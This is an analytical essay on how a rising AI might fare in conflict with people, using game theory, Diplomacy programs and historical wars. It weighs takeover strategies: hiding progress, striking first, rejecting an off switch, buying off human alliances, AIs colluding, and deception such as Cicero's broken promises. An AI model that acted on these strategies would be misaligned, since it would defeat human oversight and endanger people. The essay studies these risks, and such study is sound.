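In the summer of 2002 the US military ran a $250 million exercise in which an American force, Blue, faced a regional power, Red, in an imagined war set in 2007. Blue had better technology, some of which did not yet exist. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. According to the National Security Archive (2024), when the fighting began, Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated US Navy battle group in ten minutes.

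Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which became public only in 2024, explains how Red avoided contests it would have lost. Blue could intercept radio, telephone and satellite messages, so Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier and directed aircraft takeoffs with flashing lights from control towers. Red's commanders had known one another for years, so they could act on general instructions. When Blue issued an ultimatum, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first.

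Blue had some warning. Nearly two weeks earlier, it had noted in an intelligence assessment that Red was practising simultaneous strikes from sea and air against a major ship. The day before the attack, Red flew a rehearsal over land with about two thirds of the aircraft it planned to use. Blue was preparing for a different kind of war and did not react.

The exercise's control group then changed the result. A retired naval officer had judged that Red's strike put major warships and four amphibious ships out of the fight. The control group ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, so that Blue could carry on. From 29 July the exercise director took most of Red's decisions out of Van Riper's hands. Staff told Red to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them. New rules for the night shift allowed Blue, but not Red, to start a fight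 on land. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the staff had Red surrender two of them. When Blue could not find Red's commander, the staff scripted his location until his planned death.

Van Riper, who called the exercise rigged, was not a neutral witness. The report also mentions a fault that helped Red, which was that the simulation prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched weapons. According to a re-evaluation, correcting this would have saved one ship. The control group also had practical reasons to intervene, because live troops were waiting to take part and some of the computers were also in use for real operations.

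Millennium Challenge shows how much a side with fewer resources can gain when it may choose its own methods. It doesn't show a less capable mind beating a more capable one, because Red was weaker only in equipment, and nothing suggests that its commander, Van Riper, was worse than his opponent. In the terms used for handicap chess, open rules reduced H, the value of Blue's head start. An AI that began with few resources would be in Red's position, and people, with their armies and data centres, would be in Blue's. The exercise is therefore at least as encouraging for the AI as for people. Blue also had help that people wouldn't have in a real conflict, because the control group refloated its sunken ships.

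### Choosing the contest

Suppose an AI and its human opponents could fight in either of two ways, and the AI is rated 800 points above them in one and 200 points below them in the other. These numbers are invented.

| Who chooses the contest | AI's expected score |
|---|---|
| The AI | 99% |
| A coin flip | 62% |
| People | 24% |

Neither side's skill at any contest changes across the three rows. The choice of contest alone moves the AI from near-certain victory to being the underdog. A rating measures skill within a task, but the ability to choose the task is a separate skill and may matter more.

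Red had this ability for a few days in 2002, until the referees removed it. The Dota team that won ten in a row had it to a small degree, while Banger tried for it and failed. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the Heron pilot never had it, because they could do only the task their developers had chosen. Their records are therefore little evidence of how a more general AI would use it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI turns a struggle for power into a medical emergency, in which people need its help and have no reason to fight.

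Choosing the right contest takes judgement about unfamiliar situations, which is where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to be weakest. But a side doesn't have to be good at everything if it can limit the conflict to what it has practised. An AI that has an enormous lead at breaking into computers but understands little about war would do well to avoid anything resembling a war.

Limiting what an AI can reach also limits which contests it can choose, and is the counterpart of Smerdon's blocked positions. Each new connection gives the AI more contests to choose from. The danger is that people will judge the connection only by its intended task, as Blue's planners judged commercial ships.

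## Refusing to play, and conflicts with more than two sides

A side that can choose the kind of contest may also be able to refuse any contest. Ratings don't measure this ability, because they come only from games that people played. A chess player who doesn't turn up loses by default, but most conflicts have no arbiter to award the other side the win.

### Four ways to refuse

After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene in 217 BC, the Roman general Fabius declined every pitched battle. He followed the Carthaginians through the hills and attacked their foraging parties instead. Many Romans found this humiliating. Rome went back to fighting, lost tens of thousands of men at Cannae the next year, and then returned to Fabius's method. Hannibal left Italy in 203 BC without having taken Rome. Delay worked because Rome could raise new armies and Hannibal could hardly replace his losses.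 In a conflict with an AI that was improving faster than its opponents, delay would help the AI.

A second way to refuse to play is to settle. The United States bought the Louisiana territory from France in 1803, and senators' threats of force apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell.

A third option is to threaten to destroy the prize. During the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to blow up its main Alpine railway tunnels, which Germany and Italy used for freight. An invader could have conquered the country but lost much of its value. Historians disagree about how much this threat influenced Germany.

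The last option is to keep the opponent out of the contest. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) gives the example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. People could keep an AI system out without violence, by not building it or not connecting it to anything important.

### What a settlement is worth

Even a side that would almost certainly win a war may prefer to settle, because wars are expensive. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes this argument precise.

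Call the whole prize 1, and suppose the winner of a war takes all of it. The stronger side, A, wins with probability p. Fighting costs A an amount c<sub>A</sub> and the weaker side, B, an amount c<sub>B</sub>, both measured as fractions of the prize. On average, war is then worth:

- to A: p − c<sub>A</sub>
- to B: 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>

Now suppose they agree to give A a share x and B the rest. A does better than by fighting if x is more than p − c<sub>A</sub>. B does better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, which means that x is less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. Both sides therefore prefer any agreement in this range:

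p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < p + c<sub>B</sub>

As long as fighting causes losses, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war, and the range of those agreements is as wide as the two sides' combined losses. With a 400-point rating gap and no draws, the stronger side's chance of winning, p, is 0.91. If each side loses 0.05 of the value of what is in dispute by fighting, whoever wins, then any split that gives the stronger side between 0.86 and 0.96 is better for both than war.

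| Rating gap | Stronger side's chance of winning | Shares for the stronger side that both prefer to war | Least the weaker side would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 | nothing |

A large gap therefore gives the stronger side a large share of the prize, but not necessarily all of it. The last row is worse for the weaker side, which would rather give up everything than fight once the gap exceeds about 510 points. At an 800-point gap it might still keep up to 6%, but only because the stronger side also wants to avoid the losses of a war.

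The model doesn't determine where in the range the two sides will settle. At a 400-point gap, the weaker side's share could be anywhere from 4% to 14%, so good bargaining could more than triple it. People may not be better at bargaining than AI. *PieArena* (2026) tested AI agents on negotiation exercises from business-school courses and found that several matched or exceeded top students.

Deterrence works by raising c<sub>A</sub>, which is what the AI loses by fighting. If people could raise it to half the value of the prize, an AI with a 91% chance of winning should still accept a share of 0.41 instead of fighting. But the AI has to care about what people threaten to destroy and believe that they would destroy it. Blowing up data centres and power stations would also hurt the people who did it, and an AI with copies elsewhere might not lose much.

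AI models may also differ in how they respond to threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study that puts models in charge of simulated nuclear crises, describes an earlier tournament of repeated games in which each player could cooperate with the other or betray it. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who betrayed it, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. A threat that would restrain one model might be unnecessary or useless against another.

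### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Since a deal better than war nearly always exists, Fearon asks what stops people from finding it. One answer is that the two sides may expect different results. If each were certain of winning a $100 prize at a cost of $20, neither would accept less than $80, and no split of the $100 could satisfy both.

A less extreme disagreement can also prevent a deal. An AI that correctly believed it was 400 points stronger would demand at least 0.86, while people who thought the gap was only 200 points would offer at most 0.81. With these costs, any human estimate below about 250 points rules out a deal. Errors of that size, about 150 points, are common even in estimates of how much stronger one Go program is than another.

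The stronger side may be unable to reveal its strength without losing its advantage. Both sides have reason to exaggerate, so a claim alone proves little, and real proof may show the opponent how to respond. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not have corrected the Russians without explaining how it planned to win. Similarly, an AI could not prove that it was able to shut down a power grid without showing people which flaw to repair.

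Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between people and AIs. Test scores do not translate into chances of victory, there are no past wars between the two to learn from, and many people may find it hard to take an AI seriously as an opponent. Better testing would help with some of this.

### Promises that neither side can trust

A deal can also fail when both sides agree on the odds. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a deal, neither can trust the other to keep it.

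In the model, let p<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and p<sub>s</sub> its chance if it strikes second. A settlement that neither side wants to break exists only if:

p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> < c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>

With costs of 0.05 each, a settlement is stable only if striking first improves A's chances by less than 10 percentage points. An AI that would win 91% of the time by striking first and 76% by striking second could not reach a stable settlement with people. Both sides might gain from striking first, since a cyberattack works best before anyone repairs the flaw it uses, and people could most easily shut down an AI that did not expect it. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes war by itself. The European powers of 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July.

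Shifting power is more dangerous. Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two years, each side loses 0.1 by fighting a war, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. Suppose also that people would win a war with an AI 76% of the time this year, but only 24% of the time next year.

If people attack now, they can expect 2 × 0.76 − 0.1 = 1.42. If they wait, the AI can offer them the whole of this year's prize, but next year they would accept as little as 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.14 to avoid a war. That makes 1.14 in total, so they should attack. Yet both sides would do better than in a war if people kept three quarters of the prize in both years. The AI could promise this, but by next year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

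Fearon's own version has no final year. If each side values next year's prize at δ times this year's, and the AI's chance of winning rises once, from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>, people should attack first when:

δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9 and people would lose the equivalent of half a year's prize by fighting a war. The AI's chance of winning could then rise from 50% to 56%, a gain of about 43 rating points, without making it worthwhile for people to attack. With a larger jump, even the most generous offer this year would be too small to prevent an attack. Powell (2006) reaches the same general conclusion, that large and rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

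This is probably the hardest obstacle to a settlement with an AI that is growing stronger. Better information doesn't remove it, because people who measured the AI's progress accurately would see more clearly what they stood to lose. Goldstein expects the balance of power to keep shifting as developers use more computing power, new abilities appear suddenly and AIs help improve AIs. An AI that expected people to act early would also have reason to hide its progress or strike first.

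A rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength. An AI, for example, might accept a limit on its computing power, or an off switch that people control. But accepting the switch would weaken its position in every later negotiation. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

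Powell argues that even when a prize can't be divided, as may be true of control of the world, there are still agreements that both sides prefer to war. For example, they could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage of fighting. The difficulty is again trust, because the loser would have to accept the result.

If a war did start, the two sides might still agree to limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, holding back makes sense only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. Human armies have used coastlines, cities and the difference between soldiers and civilians as recognisable limits. An AI may have no territory or civilians, so there would be fewer obvious limits for the two sides to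 agree on.

All of this assumes that the AI would lose something by fighting. Goldstein limits the argument to AIs of roughly human power, because people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, which introduces his paper, said that working out how ants might negotiate seems like a small part of their survival problem. As p approaches 1 and c<sub>A</sub> approaches 0, the bargaining range shrinks to a point at which the AI takes everything.

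### The limits of refusal

People can refuse a contest only if they know it has begun. Fabius could see Hannibal's army, but an AI that was earning money, gaining customers and collecting passwords might look like a successful product until it was too strong to exclude.

Refusing may also work only if everyone does it. If 20 companies could each build a dangerous AI, and each had an independent 95% chance of deciding not to, there would be only a 36% chance that all 20 would refuse. Governments might try to force the rest to comply, which is also dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's model to countries racing to build superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk that one will attack another to stop it from getting there first. Trying to avoid a contest with an AI could therefore lead to a war between people.

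Refusing an opponent's demands does people more harm once they depend on that opponent. Suppose an AI and its human opponents each have an even chance of winning a conflict, and fighting would harm people by the equivalent of 0.05 of the prize, whoever wins. People can then expect 0.45 from fighting, so the AI can demand at most 0.55. If the AI also runs their hospitals, banks and power grids, and losing those services would raise the harm to 0.30, it can demand up to 0.80, even though its chance of winning is the same.

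### A duel with three people

Adding a third side to a conflict can give a weaker side a better chance of winning than a stronger one, as a well-known puzzle shows. Three people, A, B and C, hit their targets 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. They draw lots for the order, then take turns firing one shot until only one is alive.

In a duel between any two of A, B and C, with who fires first chosen at random, the more accurate shooter is the favourite. A beats B 60% of the time and C 75% of the time, and B beats C 67% of the time. A rating based on these duels would put C last.

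When all three fight, A and B should shoot at each other, since each is the other's most dangerous opponent. C should miss on purpose. If C hit B, A would certainly kill C on the next shot. If C hit A, B would have the next shot, and C would survive only one time in nine. By waiting until A or B is dead, C gets the first shot at the survivor:

- If A shoots before B, A kills B. C then has one shot at A and survives 50% of the time.
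- If B shoots before A, B kills A 80% of the time, and C wins the duel that follows with probability 5/9. The other 20% of the time, A kills B and C again survives half the time. Altogether, C survives 54% of the time.

The two cases are equally likely, so C, the worst shot, survives 52% of the time, compared with 30% for A and 18% for B.

This depends entirely on A and B treating each other as the main threat. If they instead agree to kill C first and then fight each other, C no longer gains by waiting and does best by shooting at A.

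| | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B shoot at each other first | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| A and B shoot at C first | 43% | 55% | 2% |

The agreement helps both A and B, but A has a strong reason to break it. If A has the first shot and kills C as promised, B shoots next and A survives only 20% of the time. If A kills B instead, A survives 50% of the time. If A and B were powerful AIs and C were humanity, people's safety would depend on the AIs being unable to trust each other. AIs that were copies of one model, or could inspect each other's code, might find it easier to trust each other than gunslingers do.

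The puzzle also assumes that shots never hit a bystander. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* warns that the losses from failed bargains may grow massively as the parties become more capable. People could suffer badly in a war between two AIs even if neither was trying to harm them.

### Programs that negotiate

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to real politics. Seven players representing European powers negotiate in private, then all move at once. They need one another's help to gain territory, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

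Skill against one opponent does not always carry over to play against several. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), a program that had taught itself superhuman play in two-player versions of the game did poorly among several people. It had learned to play in ways that potential human allies did not expect.

Cicero, a Diplomacy program built at Meta, combined a language model trained on human games with a planner that predicted what each player would do. In 2022 it played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored 25.8% on average, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. If each game were a raffle in which the seven players held tickets in proportion to their strength, Cicero would need about 2.1 tickets for each opponent's one to average that score. This corresponds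 to a rating gap of about 130 points, far smaller than the gaps between programs and people at chess.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later ran 24 games in which people knew that some of the other players were programs. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled. It won mostly through tactics. In games between copies of Cicero, being able to send messages hardly changed the results. People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading another human to change a move.

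The human players got better at recognising Cicero as each game went on, and told it far more deliberate lies than they told one another, but this did not stop it from winning. Cicero also broke promises. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, secretly planned with Germany to deceive England. It convinced England that France would guard the North Sea, then told Germany that the attack could go ahead. But Wongkamjan and colleagues detected more broken promises from people than from Cicero, although about half of the cases their method flagged were false alarms.

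More recent agents are general language models without special training for Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, found that larger models generally did best. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 each played France against six copies of a small model. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. With negotiation, its lead was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The paper suggests that o3's agreements held it back.

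*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested people against newer models in a four-player game of conquest with private deals and hidden information. Forty university students and staff played 82 games, each against three AI agents, and won 41.5% of them. A mixed group of AI models won 22% from the same starting positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, won 44.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human result.

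The people drove harder bargains. They promised to send troops to an opponent in about 6% of deals, compared with 38% for the mixed group and 52% for Gemini. They also kept fewer of their promises than Gemini. But the models' generosity was easy to change. Telling agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22% to 33%, so their weakness here may be due more to how developers trained them to behave than to a lack of ability.

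### Combining against the leader

Players in a game with several sides can gang up on whoever is ahead, which chess doesn't allow. If a contest works like a raffle in which the leader holds ten tickets and each opponent holds one, the leader beats a single opponent 91% of the time, but ten opponents who pool their tickets have an even chance. Pooling helps more in some contests than in others, since ten armies can attack from ten directions but ten beginners sharing a chessboard still play like beginners.

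The other sides may not see the leader as a threat. In 2022 a program called Diplodocus ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games in a Diplomacy tournament where players could not exchange messages. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), all the experts consulted also named a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with. A useful AI could likewise be the world's most popular partner while it was taking the lead.

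Opponents can also recognize the threat too late. Suppose an AI's strength starts at 1 and doubles every year, while its opponents' combined strength stays at 12. The opponents would win 92% of the time if they fought at the start, but 43% of the time if they waited four years.

A leader can also pay some opponents to stay out. Suppose two human blocs each have a strength of 6. If they fight the AI together and win, they split the prize equally. Each bloc loses 0.05 by fighting.

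| AI's strength | AI's chance against both blocs | AI's chance against one | Most the AI would pay one bloc to stay out | Least that bloc would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 63% | 17% of the prize | 22% |
| 30 | 71% | 83% | 12% of the prize | 9% |

Only the stronger AI can offer a bloc enough to leave the alliance. As an AI gets stronger, each bloc expects less from fighting it and will accept a smaller offer. A far-sighted bloc would ask for more, because once the AI had beaten the other bloc, nobody would be left to make it honour the deal.

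Napoleon benefited from this for years. Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain fought France in alliances that kept breaking up as members lost battles or accepted separate peace terms. At Tilsit in 1807, Russia changed sides, and France left it free to take Finland from Sweden. All four powers were fighting France together by August 1813, and Paris fell the following March. But they had combined after Napoleon lost most of an army in Russia and already looked beatable. An AI might never show such weakness, so an alliance that waits for it might never form.

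AIs might ally with one another. People would then face an alliance instead of rivals that kept one another in check, as C does when A and B agree to shoot C first. Goldstein suggests that AIs could start by going on strike together or pooling money, and later organise their own protection, without a formal government. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already coordinated on a much smaller scale.

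titotal's suggestion of using a weaker, controllable AI against a rogue one is an attempt to bring in a third side that helps people. It would work best if the two AIs had conflicting aims and could not make reliable promises to each other. If the rogue AI could offer the weaker one something that people would not, such as freedom from human control, it might buy off the ally they were counting on.

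## What the record of wars says about strength and victory

The raffles in the last section follow a simple contest success function, a formula economists use to convert each side's forces into its chance of winning. We can also use these functions to express an army's strength in rating points, and check the result against real battles.

### From force to rating points

The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two families of these functions. In the ratio form, what counts is how many times larger one force is than the other. If the forces are F1 and F2, then:

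first side's chance of winning = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive superior force is. With m at 1, the contest is a plain raffle. Near 0 it is almost a coin flip, and at high values the larger force nearly always wins. The odds are (F1/F2)^m, and setting them equal to the logistic model's 10^(D/400) gives the rating gap:

D = 400 × m × log10(F1/F2)

With m at 1, three times the force is worth 191 points and ten times the force is worth 400.

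In the difference form, what counts is how many more units one side has:

first side's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(F1 − F2)))

This is the logistic model under another name. Replacing forces with ratings and setting k to 0.00576 (the natural logarithm of ten, divided by 400) gives the chess formula.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, compares the difference and ratio forms using two fighters against one. The difference form gives the pair the same chance of winning as 1,001 fighters against 1,000, while the ratio form gives them the same chance as 2,000 against 1,000. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information. He thought the difference form suited conflicts in which the loser can hide and the winner gets tired or distracted, because it gives even a side that commits nothing some chance of success.

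Hwang tested the ratio and difference forms on 315 European battles of the seventeenth century, using the number of men on each side. The ratio form fitted better, though it picked the winner only 68% of the time, against 65% for the difference form. A more general formula that includes both also came out close to the ratio form. So the logarithm of an army's size, not the size itself, behaves roughly like a rating, which means that doubling an army adds about the same number of points whatever its initial size.

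### How decisive are numbers?

For the seventeenth-century battles, Hwang estimated m at 0.70. For 188 cases from the Second World War the estimate was 3.42, which makes a modest superiority far more valuable:

| Force ratio | Gap at m = 0.70 | Gap at m = 1 | Gap at m = 3.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 85 | 120 | 412 |
| 3 to 1 | 134 | 191 | 653 |
| 10 to 1 | 282 | 400 | 1,368 |

An army with twice its opponent's force would win 62% of battles at the lower value of m and 91% at the higher one. Changes in warfare over three centuries may explain the difference, but the two estimates also rest on different measures of strength. The later data came from the retired US Army colonel Trevor Dupuy, who compared the two sides' "combat power" instead of counting men. A headcount is a poor measure of an army's strength, and such errors bias the estimate of m towards zero, much as errors in ratings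 make favourites look stronger than they are.

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, had approached the question from the other end during the First World War, by modelling how two armies wear each other down. Suppose every soldier can fire at any enemy. Each side's losses per minute are then proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

- rate of change of x = −κy
- rate of change of y = −φx

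Here x and y are the sizes of the first and second armies, φ is the effectiveness of each soldier in the first, and κ is the effectiveness of each soldier in the second. Under Lanchester's square law, φx² − κy² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side whose effectiveness multiplied by the square of its size is larger wins. An army of 1,000 that fights 800 equally effective soldiers wins with 600 left, because 1,000² − 800² = 600².

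If soldiers can't see their targets and fire into an area, their hits also depend on how many enemies are in it. Numbers are then no longer squared, and the side with the larger product of effectiveness and numbers wins. An army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers 100 times as effective under the square law, but only ten times as effective under this linear law. Hiding therefore greatly helps a small force of good fighters.

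Under the square law, an army also does better by fighting its enemy in parts. An army of 1,000 would lose to 1,400 equally good soldiers fighting together. If it could fight two groups of 700 one after the other, it would have 714 men left after beating the first and 141 after beating the second.

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, so the square in his law doesn't mean that m is 2. Hirshleifer treats the equations as the limit in which m is infinite. Hwang thinks this can mislead, because the equations approximate a random process, and the approximation is good only when the armies are large and unevenly matched.

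Both approaches leave out much of what generals do. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that "force employment", the doctrine and tactics an army uses, is a key factor in who wins modern battles. In Hwang's summary of the argument, superior numbers can sometimes be almost irrelevant. An army that disperses and uses cover gives its enemy fewer targets, which moves the fight from the square law towards the linear one. Dupuy found a similar effect in 81 engagements from 1943 and 1944. German units consistently fought better than Allied units of the same strength, though Germany still lost the war.

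Hwang's formula has room for such differences, as a multiplier on one side's odds. In rating points, a multiplier becomes an addition:

rating gap = points for skill + 400 × m × log10(F1/F2)

This has the same form as D − H, the formula used for the handicap games, with H now the value of superior force in rating points. Suppose an AI commands a thousandth of the force that people do. To have an even chance, it needs a skill advantage of about 840 points if m is 0.70, 1,200 points if m is 1 and 4,100 points if m is 3.42. The lowest figure is less than Stockfish's lead over Carlsen, and the highest is far more than its lead over an amateur. The value of a large human head start therefore depends heavily on m, and estimates of m from two sets of battles are very different.

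### Two hundred unequal wars

Wars are longer than battles and have political aims, so m could be quite different for them. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) collected wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger, measuring strength as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, since large powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

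That is a ratio of at least ten to one before the halving, which sounds more lopsided than it is. The measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, so a country with 3.2 times as many of each as its opponent meets the threshold. The American war in Vietnam was well beyond it, at 53 to 1 after halving.

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2005) extends the count to 200 wars, of which the stronger side won 71.5%. A rating gap of only 160 points gives the same expected score. Every war had a strength ratio of at least ten to one, so on the ratio form, m is at most 0.4 for this measure of strength.

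The share also fell steeply over time:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 349 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 235 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 108 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | −8 |

With 43 wars in the last period, chance alone could move the figure by about 15 percentage points either way, but the decline from the first period is too large to be luck.

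The stronger side's score is low partly because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for that side. An Elo-style score would give half a point for a stalemate. If one war in ten had ended in stalemate, this would raise the stronger side's score from 71.5% to 76.5%, and the equivalent rating gap from 160 points to 205.

The measure of strength also leaves out technology, which the book treats as a multiplier of power rather than part of it. As a result, the article's list counts the Second Opium War, the Sino-Japanese War of 1894 and the Six-Day War of 1967 as losses for the stronger side, which makes sense only if China and the Arab states were the strong sides. Britain, France, Japan and Israel were all better armed or better organised than the opponents they beat. Some of the weak side's victories were therefore won by a small, advanced force against a large, less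 advanced one. For anyone who expects an AI to start with few resources and superior technology, those wars count in the AI's favour.

### Why strong sides lose

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one attacks the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic targeting of civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but only 37% when one was direct and the other indirect. In rating terms, the stronger side went from 200 points ahead to 92 behind, a swing of about 290 points with no change in either side's size.

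That swing is a rough figure because only 22 of the listed wars fall into the mismatched group. The coding is also inconsistent. The article's text counts the American war in Vietnam as mismatched, while its appendix counts it as matched. Strategy also doesn't explain the whole decline, since the stronger side won only about 60% of the matched wars that the appendix lists from 1950 onwards.

Andrew Mack had earlier argued that strong countries lose small wars because they care less about them. Their survival isn't at stake, so a frustrated public or rival politicians eventually force them to withdraw. Arreguín-Toft accepts that this happens, but argues that it happens only when a war lasts unexpectedly long. Mismatched wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for other wars. On this account, the United States had beaten North Vietnam's forces by 1969 and left in 1973 because American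 opinion had turned against the war.

In most wars of this kind, the weak side "won" when the strong side went home. This would help people against a stronger AI only if the AI had somewhere else to go or something it would rather do. Guerrillas also need a refuge, a supportive population and an attacker with some moral restraint. In the Murid War, Russian troops could not defeat fighters hidden in the beech forests of Chechnya, so they cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and won. An AI that didn't care about human lives would have no reason for restraint.

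Early in a conflict, though, the AI would be the weak side. Judging by the record, a much smaller opponent wins often enough to worry about. An AI could also copy the guerrillas by hiding on many computers and avoiding open battle. But the public impatience that helped North Vietnam would probably help an AI less, because people would not be fighting a distant war they could abandon.

### Rating nations

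Chess ratings enter the debate directly in a proposal to rate countries. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, suggests giving nations and alliances Elo ratings for their ability to make war. The figures are rough personal judgements:

| Comparison | Suggested gap | Weaker side's chance by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Germany over Poland, 1939 | about 400 | 9% |
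| Poland over Luxembourg, 1939 | 400 or more | 9% or less |
| Rest of the world over the Axis, 1941 | about 300 | 15% |
| Germany of 1939 over the whole world of 1910 | about 400 | 9% |

The last row compares countries across time by imagining all of 1939 Germany moved to 1910. Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful country would have been at least 400 points ahead of the entire world of 30 years earlier, and could have taken it over. The main evidence is how quickly weapons became obsolete. Iron-hulled steamships outclassed the best fleets of 1850 within about a decade, and fighter planes facing planes 30 years older would be limited mainly by their ammunition.

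We can use the formula for force to estimate what this claim requires. Suppose the earlier world consisted of ten equal powers, and the newcomer had as many soldiers as one of them. To be 400 points ahead of all ten combined, the newcomer would need each of its soldiers to be worth 100 of theirs if m is 1, or about 20 if m is 3.42. An advantage that large is easy to believe for a warship or an aircraft, but much harder to believe for an infantryman holding a town.

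A newcomer that won the battles would also have to govern the world. The United States had many more people than North Vietnam and far better aircraft and ships, but still could not get the political result it wanted. Kokotajlo might answer that the United States held back, partly for fear of bringing China into the war, and that a country with nothing to fear from anyone would not have to.

Kokotajlo applies the 30-year figure to AI. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or AI would be able to take over the world in such a future at 30% or more. The leader would only have to keep more of its discoveries secret than any single rival did, even if everyone else combined innovated faster.

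In an invented example, a leading project makes ten discoveries a year, nine rivals make nine each, and all ten projects publish half of theirs. After four years, every project knows the same 182 published discoveries. The leader also has 20 secret ones and each rival has 18, so the leader is only 1% ahead of each rival. If the nine rivals pooled their secrets, they would have 344 discoveries to the leader's 202.

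Kokotajlo gives two replies to the possibility of such a coalition. First, sharing AI research would be harder than running a trade embargo, since research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Second, a successful coalition would be one more project, which could then hold a decisive strategic advantage itself. If the second reply is right, somebody might still get such an advantage, but it need not be a narrow leader. Whether the winner is one laboratory or a broad alliance matters a lot for most people's safety.

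Kokotajlo later had doubts too, calling one of the original post's key arguments "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and recommending against including the post in a collection of the year's best.

### Small forces and large empires

In a later essay, Kokotajlo examined real invasions instead of imaginary ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops.

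Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. If m is 1, that is a deficit of 1,200 points. Spanish armour and cannon were better than anything the Aztecs had, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough to make up the difference. Five hundred local warriors with the same equipment and training would probably not have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest of the Spanish advantage to strategic and diplomatic skill gained from earlier conquests.

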